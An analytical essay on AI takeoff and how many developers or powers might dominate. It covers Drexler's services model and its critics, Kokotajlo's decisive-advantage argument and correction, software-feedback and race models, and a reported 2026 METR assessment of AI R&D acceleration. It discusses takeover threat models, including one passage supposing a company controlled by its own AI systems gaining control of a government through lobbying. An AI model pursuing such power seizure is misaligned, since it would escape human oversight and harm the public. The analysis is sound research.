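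The number of AI systems can therefore vary separately from the number of owners:

| | One dominant owner | Several comparable owners |
|---|---|---|
| General agents | One project builds the best agent and keeps it | Several developers each build an agent of similar ability |
| Task-focused services | One company runs every service | Many firms specialise and buy from one another |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "singular governance" for a system in which one organisation controls every agent, including its objectives, its permissions and the machines it runs on. One example is a ServiceNow product in which a coordinating agent directs specialised agents across a company's departments. Such a system is an ordinary business arrangement, and nothing in the technology stops it from growing.

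In such a world, Drexler's safety measures do not prevent the owner of the services from choosing a harmful plan that works. Twenty services that criticise one another's plans may well catch a faulty plan, or stop one bad service from deceiving its users. Drexler acknowledged the general problem in his preface, suggesting that the harder questions were about what people would do with AI. Bostrom had similarly argued in *Superintelligence* that a machine that only answers questions, and works exactly as its builders intended, could still give its operator a decisive strategic advantage. Gwern Branwen quotes the passage in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

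Inferring many owners from many services also requires a theory of why firms grow or stay small. Hanson offered one in his review of the report, where he pointed out that his own argument against Yudkowsky had been about innovations, while Drexler's was about tasks. If tasks come in small pieces, no single system has to do most of the work.

Hanson based his view of firm size on research into why companies make some things and buy others. A company tends to make what it must coordinate closely with its main decisions, or what it would find hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, small firms are usually more efficient. Hanson thought people who feared giant AI systems were repeating the mistake of Marx and Engels, who expected a few giants to take over the economy. For anyone worried about very large AI firms, he suggested removing rules that favour size, such as taxes on trade between firms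 but not within them.

Hanson's theory works well for services that a customer can describe and test, such as translation or bridge inspection, but less well for AI research. A developer's research tools are closely tied to its most important decisions, and selling them would help its competitors. By Hanson's test, a developer would tend to make such tools itself and not sell them, which is how Drexler thought a wide gap might open.

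### Whether general agents would do better

Most critics of the report instead asked whether services would remain competitive with general agents. Richard Ngo, then an AI safety researcher, had discussed the ideas with Drexler several times. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he agreed that AI services might replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, but he doubted that they would remain the best technology after that. He thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and weak ones would be hard to combine into something as good as a unified agent.

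To write his essay, for example, Ngo had to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on much else that he knew. He could not see how separate services for understanding and writing would divide that work. People also use the same mental abilities for most tasks, so if many services needed similar abilities, it would be cheaper to build one system with all of them.

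He also expected companies to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive could no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice or on another AI's execution of it, the company would have no reason to keep the executive. The company's separate AI systems would merge into a single system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats from AI.

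Drexler gives reasons to think that human executives would keep their roles. Speed matters in a battle or a fast market, where people may have to hand tactical control to machines. In strategy, the quality of a decision usually matters more, and a system that can make excellent decisions can instead suggest excellent options for executives to choose from. Drexler adds that executives will want to keep their authority. That is persuasive as an account of what executives want, but less persuasive about what happens to a company whose competitors have replaced their executives with machines.

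Branwen thought competition would favor agents over tools. If a human takes up half the time a trading system needs to decide, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. In chess teams that paired people with computers, the people at first chose most of the moves, but eventually did little more than prepare openings. Branwen argued that agents would also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to look at, how long to think and which data to collect will learn more efficiently. An agent can always do a tool's job by not acting, so with enough training it should do at least as well.

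That last argument considers what the best possible agent could do but does not address cost or safety. A company might sensibly pay for a slightly worse system that it can test. Branwen recognised that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but he expected the pressure to adopt them to continue.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected based on the recent history of machine learning. Hanson quotes him as saying that networks trained from raw input to final output had beaten systems that people had divided into parts, first in vision and then in language. Shah expected services to come first, because structured systems need less computing power, but he thought a single integrated agent would eventually do better at most tasks.

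Drexler replied that broad ability covers many different tasks, each with its own inputs and outputs, so training on any one task can't produce all of it. Knowing organic chemistry, for example, is little help with ancient Greek, and vice versa. He also thought general agents looked simpler than services only because people imagined them as closed boxes, which left unexplained how the abilities inside work together.

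Scott Alexander was less sure who was right. In *Book Review* (2019), on his blog Slate Star Codex, he asked how a service could plan a defence against nuclear attack with few past examples to learn from. Drexler thought such a system would need broad knowledge and the ability to learn quickly, but not goals of its own. Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to train, and whether thinking well requires deciding what to investigate next, which is already a little like agency. He could not understand why Drexler expected no pressure to build agents eventually.

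None of this would settle how many actors there will be. Several developers might build evenly matched general agents even if Ngo and Branwen are right, and one company might own all the services even if Drexler is right. The dispute matters to the number of actors mainly because of cost. If a single general system is very expensive to build, only a few developers may be able to afford one, while cheap, specialised services could come from thousands.

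### Language models and the agents of 2026

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report. In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report and thought that his general picture of AI development had held up well, though the technology was unlike anything he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and developers could adapt it to particular jobs with further training or written instructions.

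He acknowledged that this weakened his argument that general systems would be more complicated to build. He now thought general agents were easier to develop than he had believed, and that people would probably build them. He still knew of no good argument that a powerful unified agent was more useful or safer than a group of task-focused ones, and he expected the main threat to come from people misusing AI.

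Drexler left sections 26 to 37 out of this review, saying that they were off its subject or too broad and forward-looking to summarise. He therefore did not revisit what he had written about decisive advantages and centralisation. Language models had made those passages more important, because when many services use the same few models, and training each model takes an enormous amount of computing, a large market in services can depend on a handful of developers.

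As of 2026, Drexler's critics look right about what people would build. Developers compete to sell general-purpose models that work as agents, using other software and carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Customers see value in them. A single model can also handle organic chemistry and ancient Greek, so Drexler was wrong to expect that separate subjects would need separate systems.

Drexler was closer to the truth about how the work would be organised. Developers often run agents in large teams, in which some plan, others carry out parts of the job and others check the results. Drexler described this division of labour, but the members of a team are often copies of one general model in different roles, which fits Ngo's point about shared abilities.

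Developing AI and using it are still mostly separate too. Customers generally use a fixed version of a model until its developer releases another, and no deployed system has secretly rewritten itself into a superintelligence. But developers now use their models for a growing share of AI research, so the same model can serve customers and help build its successor. That makes section 34 more relevant, because a developer can use its best model internally before anyone else can buy it.

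*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) makes a stronger version of Drexler's claim about groups. It argues that more powerful AI will come from societies of people and agents, which grow like a city rather than a single mind. The paper recommends that governments have their own AI systems to check those of companies, and that different branches of government check one another. Such checks require several independent owners as well as many agents, because a company that ran all the agents on its own machines under its own rules could overrule the checks.

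### Who took up the model

Allan Dafoe made the clearest early use of CAIS in governance, when he led the Centre for the Governance of AI at the same Oxford institute as Drexler. *AI governance* (Dafoe, 2020) describes an "AI ecology" perspective, in which the world contains many kinds of AI system and there is no single moment when a superintelligence takes over. Dafoe cites Drexler's report as one version and Hanson's *The Age of Em*, about an economy of digital workers, as another. He says this perspective adds to the older picture of one or several superintelligent agents and draws attention to different risks.

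The citation shows that Dafoe, a leading governance researcher, found the model useful, but not that Drexler persuaded him to expect several comparable developers. Drexler's drafts had circulated since 2016, so Dafoe could have encountered the ideas long before the report appeared, but he could also have formed that expectation from seeing that there were several large AI companies.

Other readers more readily inferred that many AI systems would mean many powers. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, a paper for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, contrasts Drexler's services with the traditional idea of a "singleton" superintelligent agent. Lee uses "singleton" to mean a single machine, but in Bostrom's sense it could also be a government or company that ran the world with Drexler's services.

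Safety researchers have used the model more directly. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites Drexler as a precedent for the idea that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents with complementary skills. It proposes several layers of safeguards for interactions between agents, which earlier research on multi-agent failures had also addressed. The patchwork could include fully automated firms, so a single owner might still control a large share of the agents.

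## Whether a gradual takeoff can still produce one winner

In August 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued against people who cited Christiano to claim that no single project would win. He accepted their picture of continuous growth spread across many projects. He started from a slogan he had heard from Christiano, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and called this a soft takeoff. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would be able to take over the world.

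Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in his argument. Correcting it makes clearer what determines the number of winners, and the smoothness of progress has little to do with that.

### The argument of 2019

Kokotajlo began his post, which AI Impacts republished that September, by estimating that a country in the industrial era had to be about 30 years ahead to conquer everyone else. He borrowed the rating system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time, and guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had that kind of advantage over the whole world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Fighter planes would have kept winning against planes 30 years older until they ran out of ammunition. No country got 30 years ahead, because a few great powers were always at about the same level.

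He then scaled this figure to the faster pace. If technology advances 10 times as fast, 30 years of change at the old pace takes three years, and at 100 times as fast it takes 0.3 years, or under four months. A lead of 0.3 to 3 years might therefore be decisive, and leads of that length are common in technology.

To explain how a project could get so far ahead, Kokotajlo imagined projects that each make discoveries and either publish them or keep them secret. Every project can use the public discoveries, but only the leader can use the leader's secrets. Because the leader can add its own discoveries to everyone else's published work, it can get ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which Hanson had argued it would have to do.

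One project can win this way only if its secrets last. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little during a soft takeoff, because the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its bomb four years after the United States. He also thought a project could go without revenue for about five years. DeepMind had never made a profit, and its parent company was willing to cover losses of around a billion dollars a year.

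In his scenario, the leading AI companies stop publishing early in the takeoff, when the best of them is a year ahead. Spying, sales and leaks cut the lead to six months, but by then six months of progress equal 15 to 150 years of progress in the industrial era. That range is too high, because at 10 to 100 times that era's pace, six months equal 5 to 50 years. Much of the corrected range falls short of the 30 years he thought necessary.

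He doubted that a coalition would stop the leader. Countries can embargo goods, but he thought AI progress came mostly from rare, talented people talking to one another and so was harder to pool across organisations. A coalition that kept its research secret would also need a few people in charge, so it would itself be a project that might win. When readers pressed him, he said he expected two or three coalitions of almost equal strength, which would still be a multipolar world.

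### Objections from history and trade

One reader objected that the Germany of 1939, if moved back to 1910, would have run out of fuel because the world of 1910 could not have supplied its army. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have conquered western Europe before its fuel ran out. The reader also pointed to Afghanistan, where the United States had roughly a 30-year lead in weapons and still suffered a political defeat.

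Others noticed that the post moves from countries to companies. A country 30 years ahead has better engines, steel, medicine and guns, while an AI company with an equivalent lead has better software, which it must still turn into power over the people who control factories and armies. An AI project that spends a billion dollars a year is also only about 1/100,000 the size of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match the rest of the world, whereas a great power would need only a few doublings.

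Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor guide to who can take over. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico he had less than 1/100,000 of the region's income, and three years later he ruled it. But Cortés had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population he was fighting. The case is good evidence that small groups sometimes defeat large ones, but we can't infer much from it about how much technology they need.

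Christiano objected that most projects pay to use other people's private innovations, and a project that sells nothing has less money for computing power, staff and other companies' technology, so it falls behind rivals that do sell. DeepMind could lose money for years because AI was not yet driving rapid growth across the whole economy. Kokotajlo came to see that in a soft takeoff, investors rich enough to fund the leading project one year might look poor a few years later. He suggested that a government could avoid this problem by taxing the booming economy and spending the money on a secret project.

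Wei Dai, another reader, proposed a simpler solution, which is to sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. AI developers now routinely charge customers for access to a model while keeping the training methods secret. The choice between revenue and secrecy, which both Kokotajlo and Christiano had treated as hard, is much easier for software that runs on its owner's computers. Selling access still helps rivals, who can use the model in their own research, but a developer can limit this help by keeping its best model for itself, as Drexler had foreseen.

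### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo (2021) explained his main mistake, which none of these critics had found. He had confused two ways of measuring a lead. A *lead in ideas* is the number of discoveries a project has that its rival lacks, while a *lead in clock time* is how long the rival needs to reach the same point.

Suppose a field produces 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 secret ideas. A rival needs three years to catch up. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the rival needs only 0.3 years, and the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

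Kokotajlo's rule about decisive leads can be put in the same units:

| Pace of progress | Ideas a year | What 300 secret ideas are worth | Lead needed to dominate | The same lead in ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the takeoff | 100 | 3 years | 30 years | 3,000 |
| 10 times faster | 1,000 | 0.3 years | 3 years | 3,000 |
| 100 times faster | 10,000 | 11 days | 0.3 years | 3,000 |

The 2019 post argued that three-year leads are fairly common and that, during a takeoff, three years would be enough for one project to win. But if ideas come ten times faster during the takeoff, a lead that was worth 300 ideas beforehand must grow to 3,000 to remain a three-year lead. Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produces only a small share of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the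 twentieth century.

The result is different if every project keeps all its discoveries secret. Each project then speeds up only through its own work, so the follower goes through the same stages as the leader, but later. If a project's ideas double every year, and the leader has 800 and the follower 100, the follower is three years behind. Three years later they have 6,400 and 800. The gap has grown from 700 ideas to 5,600, but it is still three years. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The leader's advantage in ideas passes the 3,000 mark a little over two years into the takeoff.

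Real projects publish papers, sell products and lose staff to competitors. Kokotajlo therefore also considered a leader that gets 10% of its new ideas from its own work and 90% from public sources. If both projects receive 900 public ideas a year, and the leader finds another 100 while the follower finds another 90, a lead of 300 ideas grows to 330 after three years. But the follower is by then gaining 990 ideas a year, so it could reach the leader's total at that point in four months.

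One reader thought the post's title was still true, since a soft takeoff *can* lead to a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo agreed, but said his main argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion. The more widely progress is distributed, the harder it is for a leader to stay ahead. This supports the people he had set out to refute, but they had argued from the rarity of jumps, while his correction depends on how much progress is public. Even a perfectly smooth takeoff would still favour the leader if everyone kept their progress private.

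Another reader asked whether the power to dominate depends on ideas instead of years. Kokotajlo, who called his own model rough, thought it might. If it does, the table's last column matters most, but the 3,000 in it comes entirely from his guess about the industrial era. He suggested looking for evidence that the years needed for dominance had fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year.

### What survived the correction

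Kokotajlo was surprised to learn how much Christiano agreed with him about states. Christiano thought a major power could plausibly pull ahead of the others and then win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up. He doubted that a company could do the same. To have more computing power than everyone else combined, a project would need a large share of all the world's spending, and Christiano thought such a project would be closer to a coalition of states than to a firm. Kokotajlo answered that he was imagining a company, probably one already controlled by its own AI systems, that gained control of the government through better lobbying and activism, rather than one at war with the United States. Later research on seizures of power examined this possibility in detail.

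He also thought progress might be very uneven. He thought a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He did not calculate this, but the figures in the table allow a rough check. The leader begins with 300 secret ideas and needs 2,700 more. If it makes 30% of all discoveries and hides them, while everyone else publishes, it has enough once the field has produced 9,000 more ideas. That takes nine years at 10 times the old pace and about eleven months at 100 times. So a 30% share could be enough in a short takeoff, but only if progress becomes much more than 10 times faster and the leader can keep its ideas secret.

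In the most useful reply to the correction, a commenter pointed out that leaks and spying depend largely on people and institutions, which may not speed up as much as technology does. If so, as technology speeds up, a leader can hoard more and more ideas because it finds more of them before any leak out.

The size of the hoard is then easy to work out:

secret ideas = share of discoveries the leader hides × ideas a year × years before a secret gets out

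If the leader hides 30% of all discoveries and each stays secret for a year, it holds 300 secret ideas when the field produces 1,000 a year, and 3,000 when it produces 10,000. Its lead in clock time is 0.3 years in both cases. The lead doesn't automatically shrink as Kokotajlo found, because he assumed that the leader's stock of secrets would stay about the same size while the field sped up. If secrets get out 10 times sooner when progress is 10 times faster, the stock stays at 300 and the lead shrinks as he described.

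Kokotajlo accepted that the leader would benefit if its secrets leaked slowly, but was unsure whether it would benefit enough. He would predict only that a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid growth, which seems about right. Nobody in the 2019 debate had measured the leader's share of research or how long its secrets would last, and both matter more to the outcome than whether progress comes in jumps.

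### Feedback inside one developer or one country

Kokotajlo's projects speed up as they gain ideas, but he did not model how quickly. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought studied this feedback for AI software, asking whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress without more chips.

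Whether software progress accelerates or slows depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates because each improvement adds more than enough research capacity to produce the next one. If *r* is below 1, progress slows because ideas get harder to find faster than the researchers improve. In the simplest case, where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of total research effort takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. That is about 13% less time when *r* is 1.2 and about 15% more when *r* is 0.8.

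Two developers with the same chips and no contact would follow this curve a fixed time apart, but the leader's advantage in capability would depend on how fast capability was doubling. A three-month lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable as the follower when capability doubles every year, twice as capable when it doubles every three months, and eight times as capable when it doubles every month. So if *r* is above 1, a lead that means little today could be very important later, as in Bostrom's example.

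The feedback does not explain how the leader gets or keeps its lead. The follower has the same feedback, and software is easy to copy. If the follower steals the leader's latest system, it closes the whole software gap at once. Chips are harder to steal, and a developer with more of them can run more AI researchers, so an unequal supply of chips is a better reason to expect the lead in clock time to grow.

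Davidson extended the question from developers to nations in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). If all countries grow at the same constant rate, their shares of world output stay the same. But if AI and robots make growth faster as an economy gets larger, the largest economy grows fastest and could end up producing nearly all of the world's output without conquering other countries.

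Suppose the leading country has an economy of 60 and the rest of the world 40, and that each one's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. By the time the leader reaches 600, the rest have reached 100. When the leader reaches 6,000, the rest have about 118, and the leader's share of the world economy has risen from 60% to 98%.

Growth is continuous throughout this calculation, so a continuous takeoff doesn't protect against one economy getting far ahead of the others. Trade and copying do, because they let the smaller economies grow from the leader's discoveries as well as their own. Limits on land, energy and materials would also slow the leader before it got so far ahead. The calculation is closest to the case Christiano had already accepted, in which a major power pulls ahead of the rest. It provides no evidence that a single company would do so, since five evenly matched companies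 in the same country could make that country dominant in the world and still be rivals to one another.

### One developer's pace in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, provides evidence about one real developer. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

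METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying measurement as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

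METR's report doesn't establish whether this puts Anthropic further ahead, because that also depends on its rivals' pace, and METR had access only to Anthropic. If a rival continues at the old pace, Anthropic gains a year's worth of old-pace progress on it every year. If the rival doubles its own pace three months after Anthropic did, Anthropic gains only three months' worth in total, which the rival can cover in six weeks at its new pace.

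METR also calculated a figure that includes other developers' models, and it was lower, at 1.4 times the earlier rate. The difference may not mean that Anthropic was pulling away from other developers, because both explanations Bot Mutiny reports are about measurement. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

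Comparing the companies' released models would not settle the question either, because the models that matter most for further research may be unreleased. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Anthropic's rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included. Two companies could therefore seem equally advanced to their customers while one had much better unreleased models.

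The assessment is also an example of Anthropic hoarding knowledge. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believes it has knowledge that its rivals lack and could use. It keeps this knowledge secret while selling access to its models, much as Wei Dai had suggested a leader would. The public cannot tell how much Anthropic is withholding, and Anthropic may not know what its rivals keep secret.

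Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning has four steps:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the software. If only software progress has sped up, it must have become more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. She allows for a range of two to three times.
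2. Software progress depends on both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has grown, labour must have grown by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing just to maintain the new pace.
4. The present increase in effective labour may therefore be about tenfold.

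She considers this very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure of about 12 times in informal reports.

If this estimate is right, a rival probably could not reach the same speed by hiring, since Cotra doubts that any number of extra people would have sped up Anthropic so much. It would need AI of about the same quality, whether built, rented or stolen. But if its AI were somewhat worse, its progress would slow less than proportionately. In Cotra's simple model, a developer with half the leader's effective research labour and the same computing power would make software progress at about 71% of the leader's pace. A tenfold increase in labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress.

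Anthropic's safety thresholds do not measure how far ahead of its rivals it is. One of them applies when AI has made the company's progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much. This compares Anthropic with its own past, so the company could cross the threshold while a faster rival was overtaking it. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

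METR's figure also shows a weakness in Kokotajlo's rule, which assumes that all technology advances at a single pace. If doubling the pace halves the lead needed for domination, the required lead falls from 30 years to 15, and nobody in AI is 15 years ahead. But Kokotajlo measured pace against the Industrial Revolution, and AI in 2024 was already advancing much faster than nineteenth-century technology. Military strength also depends on many things whose progress had not sped up at all by 2026, including ships, factories and armies.

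### Forecasts for the leader

Kokotajlo now works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project. Five days after METR's assessment, he and his colleagues sharply shortened their timelines. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. It reported that even the team's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of this by November 2026.

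Their main forecast is for what they call a *superhuman AI researcher*. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of them now expect it in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's report was the largest single reason their forecasts changed, so the forecasts do not independently confirm METR's findings.

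A modest lead would matter more if these milestones came close together. A simple model by Davidson, one of those the group consulted, predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. In Bostrom's comparison of lags, a six-month lead can be decisive in a one-year takeoff. A year is also short compared with the time a government normally takes to pass a law or a rival takes to build a large data centre.

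But the forecasts do not establish how far ahead the leader will be. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) defines full automation of coding by what "the leading AI company" would choose to do. A date for that milestone therefore applies only to the first company to reach it, and the second might follow a week or a year later. The November methods also give central dates for a superhuman AI researcher that range from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. That range is wider than the likely gap between companies, so the methods could hardly distinguish a leader three months ahead from one level with its rivals.

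The group's most direct evidence on the gap is Lifland and colleagues' view that China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model too, if an American company trained one soon. In 2019 Kokotajlo expected a leader to keep its secrets well enough to build up an advantage of months or years. If the group's newer view is right, a lead in ideas may last only until the next theft, and the leader's more durable advantage would be the number of chips it has to run AI on.

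## Dafoe's research agenda of 2018 and its later revisions

While Christiano, Drexler and Kokotajlo argued about how AI would develop, Allan Dafoe was drawing up questions for people who wanted to help govern it. Dafoe, a political scientist, had studied the causes of war, including leaders' concern for their reputation and honour. While still writing the list, he gave 80,000 Hours an interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, in which he traced his research group back to the Future of Humanity Institute's work on superintelligence. The finished 53-page document, *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, came out in August 2018.

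Dafoe's agenda appeared six months after the two takeoff essays, so it should show any effect they had on governance researchers' beliefs about the number of developers. Dafoe cites the essays, but for a different purpose. His discussion of rival companies and states draws mostly on economics and international relations.

### The leading lab and its rivals

Dafoe opens by imagining that, a year later, a leading AI lab concludes that with a big push it could reach superhuman ability in strategic fields within 6 to 24 months. These fields might include hacking, persuasion, engineering and AI research itself. Nobody knows which ability will come first or how to build the systems safely. Dafoe defines the problem of AI governance as preparing for this scenario and for everything else of great importance that advanced AI might bring.

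This sounds like Bostrom's single winner, but a few lines later Dafoe asks how to keep firms and countries from racing one another. He then lists four kinds of catastrophe. Two of them require several actors: war between great powers, and *value erosion*, in which competitors keep giving up things they care about to stay competitive. The third, superhuman AI that does not share human values, could come from a single lab, but he thinks it is much more likely if labs and countries are racing. The fourth is a totalitarian regime that AI makes very hard to overthrow.

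Dafoe discusses takeoff early in the technical part, where he asks whether many important abilities might arrive together. This could happen if one general skill unlocked many tasks, or if a missing ingredient turned up when all the others were already plentiful. He illustrates the second case with a formula in which progress equals the smallest of three inputs. If the inputs are 0, 1 and 1, raising the first to 1 lifts progress from 0 to 1. He also considers AI that speeds up AI research, and systems that need far more computing power to train than to run, so that the computers used in training could then run thousands of copies.

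If the abilities arrived together, much of the work Dafoe proposes on kinds of AI and the order in which they appear "would be unproductive". He cites Hanson, Christiano, AI Impacts and others for the opposing view, and adds that AI progress has tended to be gradual, uneven and spread over many places. He does not decide between the two sides.

The takeoff essays therefore help to justify studying AI's abilities one at a time. Dafoe never uses them to argue that several developers will be evenly matched. He connects decisive strategic advantage to the military character of the technology, saying it is more likely if attacking takes fewer resources than defending, or if whoever moves first gains a great deal. He adds that technology favouring defence makes a multipolar world more stable.

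The agenda mentions Drexler once, in a footnote to a line about building AI services instead of general agents. Dafoe lists this approach among the ways to make AI safer by limiting what it can do. He treated Drexler's idea as a safety technique in 2018 and did not present it as a picture of the wider world until 2020.

Dafoe gives his reasons for expecting several actors in the sections on economics and security. An AI service costs a lot to develop and little to provide, and more customers bring more data, which improves the service. He thought this could produce an international oligopoly in which a few firms capture most of the value. Countries without such firms would try to build their own "national champions", and some might pool their companies to compete.

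The economic half of this argument is as compatible with one AI company as with five. Dafoe's examples are Google in search, Facebook in social networks and Amazon in online shopping, and he described each as effectively alone in its market. Politics is a better reason to expect more than one company, because a government that dislikes depending on a foreign monopolist can fund a rival.

Dafoe assumes rivalry between great powers, as scholars of international relations usually do. He asks what might set off an AI race, which states might form alliances, and when a government would take control of AI research. He also wants researchers to measure the money, talent, data and computing power of each important company and country, and he considers China especially poorly understood.

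### How far many actors were already the default

The agenda assumes that companies, states and coalitions will compete throughout the development of advanced AI, and Dafoe evidently saw no need to argue for this. He is much less committed to the idea that there will be several actors once advanced AI exists.

Dafoe asks how to end an AI race and describes four kinds of international body that might help. The weakest would only set safety standards. The second would also check compliance and authorise sanctions, and the third could enforce the rules itself. The strongest would hold a monopoly on strategically important AI, following the model of the Atomic Development Authority, which American officials proposed in 1946 to control nuclear materials. Dafoe also asks whether one side could form a winning coalition, and whether "one or several racers" could stabilise the world on their own by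 preventing anyone from building technology that could destroy it. He also refers to the desirable properties of "a candidate world hegemon".

The part of the agenda on ideal government, which Dafoe calls the least developed, is similarly open. He thinks "a cooperating multipolar world" might provide enough safety, but that concentrated power might be needed instead. He worries about both totalitarian capture and the tyranny of the majority.

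Dafoe thus assumed by default that many actors would take part in the race, but not that there would still be many afterwards. His view was close to that of Bostrom, who also imagined several teams racing and doubted that a multipolar outcome was desirable. Dafoe recommends four chapters of *Superintelligence* as an overview of the field, including those on decisive strategic advantage and on multipolar scenarios.

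Dafoe's interest in rivalry also probably didn't come from the takeoff essays. He finished a first draft in July 2017, seven months before they appeared, though he may have changed it a great deal afterwards. He was also already telling audiences that year that countries as well as companies might race.

### A race with one winner

To support the claim that racing makes AI more dangerous, Dafoe cites a model that Bostrom later described in *Superintelligence*. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set it up as follows:

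- There are *n* teams, and each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the others. If *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

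The number µ is the upper limit of the teams' capabilities, and it determines how much capability matters relative to safety. A team that chooses full safety loses one point from its score. If capabilities range up to 10, that point seldom changes who wins, but if they range only up to 0.1, it matters more than capability.

Suppose µ is 1.5, *e* is 1, and each of two teams knows its own capability but not its rival's. In equilibrium, a team sets its safety level at *c* / (*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), which here is half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.6 and scores 0.6. Its rival has a capability of 0.8, chooses 0.4 and scores 0.4. The stronger team wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. With five teams, each sets its safety level at a fifth of its capability. If the team with a capability of 1.2 still wins, its safety level is 0.24 and the chance of disaster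 is 76%.

Suppose the two original teams can now see each other's capabilities. The weaker team can drop its precautions entirely and score 0.8. To be sure of staying ahead, the stronger team cannot set its safety level above 0.4, the gap between their capabilities, so the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 60%. It would be 90% if the rival's capability were 1.1, and 10% if it were 0.3. Seeing the rival's capability therefore lowers the risk only when the leader is far ahead.

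Risk is lowest when teams do not know even their own capability. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the cut also adds ε to the danger in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*), or 0.75 for the two teams here. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build.

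With µ at 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% | 0% | 40% |
| Only its own | 50% | 75% | 33% | 58% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 75% | 30% | 54% |

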